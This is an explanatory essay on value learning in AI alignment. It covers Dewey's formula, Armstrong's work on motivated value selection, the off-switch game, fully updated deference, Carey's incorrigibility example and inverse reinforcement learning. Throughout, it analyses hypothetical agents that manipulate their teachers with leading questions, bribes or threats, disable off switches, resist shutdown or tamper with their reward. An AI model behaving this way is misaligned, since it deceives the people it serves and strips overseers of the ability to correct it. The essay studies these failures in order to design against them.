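# Value learning in AI alignment: what it contributes to safety and whether it advances capabilities

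## What value learning is and what part it plays in a safe AI system

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which designers build a system that learns what to value from evidence about people and acts on what it has learned. Designers use this approach because nobody can write the goal down in full. The wiki entry *Value Learning* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, took it up a few years later. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) included it in a wider research agenda, and *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) treated it on its own. Both texts are theoretical, report no experiments, and predate today's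 language models.

### Agents, utility functions and rewards

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe almost any autonomous agent as having two parts, a specified goal and an optimisation algorithm that finds the best behaviour for that goal. AI researchers typically try to improve the algorithm, often assuming, without saying so, that better optimisation brings the user more value. This assumption holds if the goal is complete.

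Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent with utility function $U$ picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes and $P(o \mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the chance that $a$ leads to $o$. Nothing else enters the choice. If $U$ gives two outcomes the same number, the agent has no ground for preferring either, however different they look to a person.

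A reward is also a number, but a learning system receives it during training or operation as a measure of how well it is doing. The difference matters once a system is capable enough to interfere with the source of the reward. Soares expected such a system to behave as intended only until it could take control of its reward channel, so he wanted goals that refer to outcomes in the world.

Soares and Fallenstein used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligent system as one that is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They expected that such a system would, by default, have incentives to acquire resources that people are using, because more resources help with nearly any goal, and to resist anyone who tried to change its behaviour. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

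### Why a goal written by hand leaves so much out

Soares gives the example of a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer. Its designers define this as finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human, which is already hard to state precisely. These instructions don't rule out stealing resources for the research, kidnapping test subjects, or building robotic laboratories until they crowd out the biosphere. A human oncologist with the same instructions wouldn't need to be warned against any of this, because she knows what other people care about and cares about much of it herself. The system is guided only by its utility function, which has no term for the biosphere.

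If an objective has no term for the biosphere, a system that optimises it will often change the biosphere substantially. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables in a problem, a system that optimises it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell likened this to the stories of the genie and of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

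Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the observation into a theorem. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the optimisation would not be finished.

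They illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is finite, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the attributes at 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The system's optimum is then about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, for a total of about 14. As the optimisation ran, overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever pair of attributes went into the objective. The early rise is part of the danger because it makes the system look successful for a while.

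Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that driving an attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster. Losses grow without limit only if the neglected attribute can fall far enough and no achievable surplus of the others can make up for the fall. The theorem does not establish whether real human values meet these conditions.

A complete list of attributes may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose objective rises with every attribute that people value but may weigh the attributes against one another differently than people do. It builds on the criticism that the earlier model considers only objectives with something missing. In one example, the agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The budget buys many cheap meals or fewer good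 ones. For every point on the frontier between the two attributes, some objective of this kind has its maximum exactly there, even at the point where no satisfaction is left. Cross and colleagues proved only that such objectives exist, and they do not know how likely training is to produce one.

Patching a faulty goal does not help much either, because each new rule blocks one way of pursuing the goal but leaves the goal itself unchanged. Soares discusses a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that maximises the amount of happiness recognised. The intelligent system would probably score highest by making a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designers insist on real humans, the system might drug them.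 If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

Designers cannot expect to foresee every route an optimiser might take, even when the optimiser is very simple. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation that included only the features people thought relevant would have ruled out that solution.

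Soares concluded that specifying values correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He based this on the assumption, which he did not defend, that human values have many separate components and that failure on one of them, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a weaker claim that does not need this assumption. It describes the objective in most real applications as a proxy for what the developer intends, because high-level human goals are hard to express in exact mathematical terms.

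His proposed solution borrows from image recognition. Programmers can't hope to write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but they can write a system that learns to do so from examples. Value learning takes the same indirect approach to goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, also thinks this may be the best hope, but he sees a difficulty specific to values. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require some further standard, so it is unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values. It is also unclear how anyone could tell what a system's values are from its physical or computational structure.

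### Understanding a goal without pursuing it

A superintelligent system would presumably work out that its designers did not want anyone kidnapped. Soares agrees but argues that this is not enough, because a system can understand the process that made it without changing what it wants. He compares it with humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction but do not therefore find contraceptives abhorrent.

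In the expected-utility formula above, knowing the designers' intentions improves $P$, the forecast of what each action will lead to, but doesn't change $U$. For example, a system that knows its operators object to kidnapping can predict that they would try to stop one and account for that in its plans.

The comparison with evolution is limited because natural selection has no intentions, whereas designers can try to tie a system's goal to what they mean. It shows that understanding a goal is not enough to make a system pursue it, but it is little guide to how hard the link between the two is to build. Soares thought that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the data to infer that they care more about whether a smiling figure has a brain than about whether there is a breeze, but that it would be hard to design the system to use that information in exactly the right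 way.

### Value learning among the three challenges of MIRI's agenda

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work of making superintelligent systems safe into three challenges:

- **Reliable pursuit of a goal.** MIRI calls this highly reliable agent design. It concerns how an agent should reason and decide so that it behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never envisioned, whatever its goal happens to be. One of its topics is Vingean reflection, reliable reasoning about a successor smarter than oneself.
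- **Tolerance of the designers' errors.** Early systems will inevitably contain mistakes, so an agent should accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who give it. The agenda's word for this property is corrigibility.
- **Specification of the goal.** Somebody has to settle what the reliable, correctable agent is to pursue. Value learning belongs here.

Progress on one challenge does not solve the others. An agent with flawless reasoning but a bad goal will pursue that goal effectively. Learning values also does not make an agent tolerant of error. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that learns its values from people would still have an incentive to resist changes to its learning framework, which might itself be flawed.

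At the end of his paper, Soares described value learning as one component of a safe system, alongside corrigibility, transparency and limits on the system's impact. He wrote that the other precautions exist to prevent disaster, but "it is value learning which could enable success". For example, being able to switch a system off does not by itself make it useful to people.

This seems right for the case Soares had in mind, a system with great control over the future, but less obviously right for a system that optimises less hard. He thought "limited optimization" was promising but left it outside his paper. Cross and colleagues favour something similar, the quantilizer, which selects from the top fraction of available actions instead of always choosing the best one. If such a design could find a cancer treatment safely, it would have succeeded, in a sense, with a much less complete account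 of human values.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a system must learn depends on what people want from it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences about the very long run well enough to act without supervision. If she died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would want. In narrow value learning, the system learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new problems. It does not substitute wildly different short-term goals that it expects would serve her better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains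 a system on people's comparisons of its outputs, is nearer the narrow end.

Christiano had the impression that researchers interested in safety for its own sake mostly thought about ambitious value learning, while more practically minded researchers mostly thought about narrow value learning. He thought most practitioners did not consider the ambitious problem a research goal, even in the long term.

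Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defined the ambitious kind more precisely in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). The task is to use human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, which an AI system then maximises so that it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah counts this as an answer only to the specification problem, the question of what behaviour people would want. To isolate that question, he assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data, including observations of how people act in arbitrary simulated environments with fake memories of their lives. Real systems lack these resources, and they might act on the utility function before the learning has converged, or meet situations so unlike the training data that the function no longer holds.

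Even on those generous terms, the target may not exist. Christiano notes that people are uncertain and inconsistent about ordinary questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and an ambitious learner would also have to decide which kinds of creatures matter and how to judge technologies nobody has foreseen. A commenter on Shah's post added that a person's values depend on their life experiences, so no collection of simulated lives could yield one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person's present self. He also acknowledged that anyone convinced by the objection has good reason to reject every framework in which an AI optimises expected utility, and said that ambitious value learning was probably the wrong goal.

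Narrow value learning avoids most of this, because the person is still there to answer when something new comes up. The worry is that it won't be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them, which requires more than correcting mistakes that a user would recognise. Christiano nevertheless thought that safety researchers had dismissed narrow value learning too quickly. People have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and finding out what they want, and a system could use its full abilities to pursue these. It could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, and the result of that deliberation could serve as a definition of their longer-term values. This approach doesn't require settling population ethics now, but it does require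 the system to learn a robust notion of "meaningful control", which nobody has shown how to guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives the narrow approach some theoretical support. Under the conditions of their theorem, a person who gives an agent an incomplete objective and can never change it ends up worse off. If she can revise the objective at regular intervals as the state of the world changes, she benefits from the agent's work, even under adversarial assumptions about how the agent behaves between revisions. This result assumes that the agent accepts each revision, so narrow value learning depends more on corrigibility than ambitious value learning would if it worked.

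## An agent that is uncertain about its own goal

### Dewey's formula

Daniel Dewey gave value learning its first formal definition in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He was writing about the "ultraintelligent" machines that the mathematician I. J. Good had forecast in 1965, which would improve themselves repeatedly until the future of human values depended on the machines' goals. Dewey first rejected reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards, as a way of giving such a machine its goal. Such an agent aims to maximise expected reward, which does not match any human goal. The danger, as Soares described, is that a capable system takes control of the source of its reward. For example, a robot whose owner presses a button after every good cup of tea could get more presses by taking the button away from her.

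An agent avoids this particular trouble if it scores whole histories instead of adding up rewards. With a fixed utility function $U$ over histories, it would pick the action with the highest $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(h)$, and a press of the button would count for nothing unless $U$ gave it a positive score. But then somebody has to write $U$ by hand. Dewey's value learner keeps the same form and replaces the single utility function with an average over many candidates:

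$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $a$ is an action open to the agent now, and $a^*$ is the one it chooses.
- $h$ is a possible interaction history, the full record of the agent's actions and observations from its start to some final moment.
- $P(h \mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the chance that $h$ comes about if it takes $a$.
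- $U$ is one candidate utility function, and $U(h)$ is the number it gives to the history.
- $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the correct candidate, given everything in $h$.

To score an action, the agent works out what it would believe about values at the end of each future that might follow. It uses those later beliefs to average the candidates' scores for that future, then weights the result by the future's probability. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong commentary on Dewey's paper, shows why the later beliefs matter with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can find out where the person is, but checking slightly lowers its score. If it judged by its present beliefs, checking would seem a waste because both destinations would look equally good. Checking is worthwhile because the drone judges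 by the beliefs it will have afterwards, when it will know which destination is right.

$P(h \mid a)$ is ordinary prediction, which improves as AI improves, and the list of candidate utility functions can be any length. The whole difficulty is now in specifying $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence about values. Dewey's agents can learn any utility function, but only if their designers supply this rule. The designers have to decide whether a spoken order is evidence, or a smile, or an order that the speaker regrets an hour later. The agent can't settle this by observation, because it needs the rule to learn anything about values from what it observes.

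*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that the formula differs little from the one with a fixed goal. The inner sum depends only on $h$. If we write it as $V(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$, the agent maximises $\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,V(h)$. So an agent that is uncertain about its goal still has one fixed utility function, which contains the designers' rule for interpreting evidence, along with any mistakes in that rule.

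### How a value learner can profit from a leading question

Consider a robot that assigns probability 0.6 to its owner wanting tea and 0.4 to her wanting coffee. Tea is worth 1 if she wants it, coffee is worth 0.5 if she wants it, and the wrong drink is worth 0. Asking her costs 0.1. If the robot acts at once, its best choice is tea, for an expected value of 0.6. If it asks an honest question, it will serve the right drink either way:

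$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

So the robot asks, and this is the behaviour that makes value learning attractive.

Suppose the robot has a third option, which is to ask "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?" in a tone that always gets the answer "tea". If its rule for evidence treats any such answer as conclusive, the robot expects to become certain that tea is right and to serve it. It scores this plan at $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, higher than asking the honest question. But the owner still wants coffee 40 per cent of the time, so the plan is really worth $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ to her, less than the $0.6$ from serving tea without asking. Under a better rule, which gives no weight to an answer she would have given in any case, the robot's belief that she wants tea stays at 0.6. It then scores the leading question at 0.5 and chooses the honest one instead.

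The naive robot correctly predicts that it will end up certain, and that certainty scores well under its rule. Better prediction would only help it find more questions of this kind.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He distinguishes learning values from learning facts because an agent already has some values while it is learning others. Those values affect how willing it is to learn and what it will do to influence what it learns. An agent that learns by asking questions could choose whom to ask, ask them when they are tired, or exploit ambiguous words. It could also choose between two versions of the trolley problem to get answers that generalise in the direction it prefers, since people react differently to pulling a lever that kills one person to save others and to pushing someone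 in front of the train. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

### Armstrong's condition for removing the incentive

It may seem safer to have the robot judge its plans by its present beliefs, which a leading question cannot alter. But that also destroys the reason to ask honestly. With probability 0.6 the owner would say "tea" and the robot would serve tea, worth 0.6 by its present beliefs. With probability 0.4 she would say "coffee" and it would serve coffee, worth only 0.2. After the cost of asking, the total is

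$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.34,$$

well below the 0.6 from serving tea at once. An agent that grades its future conduct by its current values tends to resist learning any new ones. Armstrong calls this the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard.

His own version has an agent that is evenly split on whether baking cakes or killing people is right, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Dewey's use of later beliefs removes the naive problem but leaves a subtler one. Suppose the agent has worked out that if it asks, someone will tell it that cake is moral. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, which it values at $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so it avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would scheme to be told that cake is moral.

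What goes wrong in both cases is that the agent can predict which way its values will move and can choose whether they move. Armstrong's remedy requires, for every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)),$$

where $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. In words, no action may change the agent's average expectation of what it will come to value. He calls this conservation of expected ethics and models it on a familiar property of Bayesian reasoning, that someone who knows what she will believe tomorrow should believe it today. The honest question about drinks passes. It moves the probability of tea to 1 or to 0, but the average is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, where it began. The naive robot's leading question moves the average from 0.6 to 1 and fails.

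This isn't quite enough, because some statements mix facts with values. Let Armstrong's agent be unsure whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, the one it can produce three of, though it will find out before it acts. Left alone, it will make whichever is easy and expects 1.5. Then it learns that a reliable source, if asked, will say that the moral option is the hard one. Listening would cut its expectation to 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the first condition holds, because the situation treats cake and death symmetrically and the average stays at one half. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact $f$:

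$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid f, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid f)$$

An agent that meets this condition and knows what the source would say must already believe that the hard option is moral, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen to it.

Armstrong acknowledged that he didn't know how to design such an agent, and he thought the stronger condition might be too demanding to be useful. The condition also doesn't specify which evidence is right, so a robot that keeps its belief at 0.6 whatever its owner says meets it but learns nothing. The condition removes a motive to corrupt the evidence, but somebody still has to supply a good rule for interpreting that evidence.

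He offered a second design that gives up probabilities over values. The agent maximises one utility function $u$ until a legitimate signal tells it to change to another, $v$. At that point its score becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u],$$

plus a constant. The middle term takes away what the agent expects to gain under $v$, and the last term pays it what it would have expected had the signal failed and left $u$ in place. Since the change brings neither profit nor loss, the agent has no motive to block it or hurry it along. Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues $u$ fully before the change and $v$ fully afterwards. But it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It also might not protect the machinery that updates its values, and might build other agents that lack it.

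*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a practical test for manipulation, which is whether a system would raise its expected score by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design is faulty, even if the system's only task is to pick out handwritten nines from a set of images. One way to pass is to have the agent predict its future lessons with a model that leaves out its own influence on its teachers. The commentary calls this "a sort of weird doublethink", though it notes some resemblance to how people reason about moral information. The exact formula can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible history, and the obvious shortcuts lose its good properties.

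Learning about values is generally worthwhile when an agent can't steer what it learns. Good proved in 1967 that free information about the world cannot lower the expected utility of a rational choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends this result from facts to values. It models reflection on values as splitting a coarse option into finer ones. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first neither sees any advantage in dividing it over fighting for it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that leaves both better off. Agents in the model may change their minds but can't expect in advance to change in a particular direction, a requirement close to Armstrong's. Under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values then has strictly positive expected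 utility. The theorem covers agents who make their own commitments more precise, and doesn't specify what a machine should count as evidence about someone else's.

### The off-switch game

An agent with no motive to manipulate its teachers might still ignore them when they tell it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about its goal gives an agent a reason to obey. The paper models a small assistance game, in which a robot tries to serve a person's goal without knowing exactly what that goal is. The robot is considering an act but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

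Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields $6 - 4 = 2$. If the robot waits, and she knows which case she is in, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, which yields

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that information never hurts, since the robot learns from her decision whether the act is good. The result still holds when the robot is very confident, but the incentive to wait is smaller. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the act is good expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting.

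People make mistakes, and if the robot has only a small incentive to defer, a few mistakes are enough to remove it. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case. In the first example, waiting then yields $10(0.6 - e)$, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below 0.4. Since 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong, it defers as long as it thinks she errs less often than it would. The robot that is 99 per cent sure will bypass anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time.

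Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out a smoother case, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake and the robot's belief about the act's worth $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the act go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises as the act gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good acts from bad. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she intervened at random.

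Some disobedience of this kind is sensible. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases in its definition of the problem, which asks for agents that don't try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in others. It also drops an older requirement that agents never cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

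Making an agent more uncertain about its goal can make it more obedient but less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes, the model also assumes an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and how to build one is an open problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a generalisation by Garber and others in which the two players know different things, and private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. This matters most for very capable systems, which would often know things that their supervisors don't.

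### When the agent has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called an important limitation. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI based an objection to the whole approach on this possibility and called it the problem of "fully updated deference".

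*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection with an absurd machine that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the machine now guesses between the other two, it can expect only half of the best possible score. It would rather shut down and let people pursue what they really want, as long as the result is worth more than half of the best score by its own standard. With a million possibilities instead of two, almost any human success would be enough to make shutting down better than guessing. But by its own standard, the machine does better than either if it refuses to shut down, finds out which of its theories fits people best, and then pursues that one.

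The same thing happens in the numerical example if the robot has more to gain by continuing. Suppose that when the proposed act is bad, some other act would be worth 10, and the robot could find out which act is good by studying people, at a loss of 1. Waiting for the human's verdict still yields 6, but disabling the switch, studying people and then acting yields 9. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain. Giving it doubts that no observation could resolve doesn't help, because it would then learn nothing from a human reaching for the switch either, and would have no reason to defer.

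Defenders of the approach can reply that if the robot's idea of her goal is correct, she gets the 9 too, so switching it off would have been a mistake by her own standards. The arithmetic seems right to me, and it narrows the disagreement.

The objection applies when the agent's rule for learning from evidence would lead it, once all the evidence is in, to something other than what people value. The agent is then the fixed maximiser of $V(h)$ again, and its early uncertainty has only delayed the conflict.

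A small programming error can make an agent that is uncertain about its goal disregard human instructions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; CIRL is an older name for assistance games) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is a fact about the human that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, and the robot calculates the value as 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises and whatever it has learned about $\theta$. In 5 per cent of cases this loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because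 the faulty robot still calculates that carrying on is worth more.

The theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's goal are correct given the evidence. Carey then tried a robot with hard-coded obedience to the shutdown order. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her, which gives an expected value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The protection fails if the robot can avoid the state where she can press the button. A large reward for shutting down makes robots that work correctly shut down too. A simple version of Armstrong's indifference works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward even trivially. Carey concluded that a value learner needs a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even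 when the rest of the system is wrong.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued over how much this matters in an exchange that the Astral Codex Ten post reproduces. Russell objected that a rule for learning values is real progress, just as a proven algorithm for square roots improves on guessing the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human values, but denied that this helps with shutdown, since an agent whose rule yields the wrong values will still prefer to extract the information it needs and then act on those values. Russell also maintained that the agent would let people switch it off, and stressed that it starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. His account fairly describes a system that has much left to learn and people as its best source, but it is less reassuring about a system that can foresee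 learning the rest without them.

Much of the formal work of 2025 and 2026 no longer relies on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with an agent that maximises expected reward and can either switch itself off for a reward of 0 or tamper with its reward to fix it permanently at a very high level. Some catastrophic states also carry a small positive reward, so even these score better than shutdown. The paper puts safety in separate utility terms that rank above the task, so the agent does not need to be unsure of anyone's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but adds preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and utilities in which no amount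 of one good can make up for the loss of another.

All these designs assume that engineers can choose the form of an agent's goal. The Astral Codex Ten post notes that gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks, offers no natural way to insert uncertainty about values. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. There may be another way to make trained systems deferential. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a mechanism it attributes to Christiano, in which training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown plausibly makes corrigibility a stable result. Experiments are needed to test this, because the theorems about ideal agents cannot settle it.

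## Inferring values from human behaviour

Designers of a value learner have to decide what counts as evidence about values, and the most plentiful evidence is what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to estimate the reward she seems to be pursuing.

### From behaviour to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for inferring a reward from behaviour. The methods take a description of a person's surroundings (the states she can be in, the actions open to her, and where each action is likely to lead) and a record of what she does. In the simplest case, the record is a complete policy, which gives her action in every state. More realistically, it is a limited set of observed sequences. The methods return a reward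 function under which her behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would have produced more reward.

When circumstances change, inferring the reward behind a person's behaviour is more useful than copying the behaviour. For example, if roadworks block a driver's usual route, copying her usual turns won't help, but a system that has inferred that she wants to get to work on time can find another route, perhaps a better one than she would have found.

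Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. If every outcome has a reward of zero, for example, all behaviour is optimal. Less trivially, someone who walks to work through a park may love the park or may just be taking the shortest route. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. This selects a single reward, but it provides no evidence that the person has that reward.

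Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the person's ranking of outcomes. Watching her in other surroundings can, in principle, resolve the rest. If the park gate is locked one morning and she goes around to enter from the other side, she probably likes the park. But people don't always do what is best by their own standards, and this method works only if they do.

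### What a noisy choice reveals

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to model the person as a noisy chooser, who is more likely to take an option the more she values it:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward she gets from option $a$, and the sum runs over all her options. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she acts on her values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she nearly always takes the best option. If $\beta$ is negative, she tends to take what she values less.

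Suppose someone chooses between cake and fruit every day and picks cake 73 per cent of the time. Let $\Delta R$ be the reward of cake minus the reward of fruit. With two options, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\Delta R}} = 0.73, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta\,\Delta R = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

The data fix only the product. All of these explanations fit equally well:

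| Explanation | $\beta$ | $\Delta R$ | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mild taste for cake and good judgement | 10 | 0.1 | Cake, though fruit is nearly as good |
| A strong taste for cake and poor judgement | 0.1 | 10 | Cake, even at some trouble |
| A dislike of cake, acted on perversely | −1 | −1 | Fruit |

Watching ten thousand more desserts would measure the 73 per cent more precisely and leave the table exactly as it is.

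Setting $\beta$ to 1 only changes the units, as long as the same positive $\beta$ applies to all the person's choices. But people judge some things better than others. Suppose she also picks a quiet flat over a noisy one 73 per cent of the time. If the system uses the same $\beta$ for both choices, it infers that she cares about quiet as much as about cake. But if she chooses desserts with $\beta = 10$ and flats with $\beta = 0.1$, because noise is hard to judge on a short visit, then quiet matters to her a hundred times more. The system would therefore badly misjudge any trade-off it had to make between the two on her behalf.

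### Why simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the problem isn't specific to this formula. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, the process that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the machine knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, so it can already predict everything she will do. It must still find the right pair among those that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

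Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return. Whatever the machine then does on her behalf, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

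Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She values nothing, and simply happens to behave as she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational about it.
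- She hates doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly irrational about it.

Running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so every correct explanation must contain enough information to generate that policy. Each of these three explanations consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so no rival can be much shorter.

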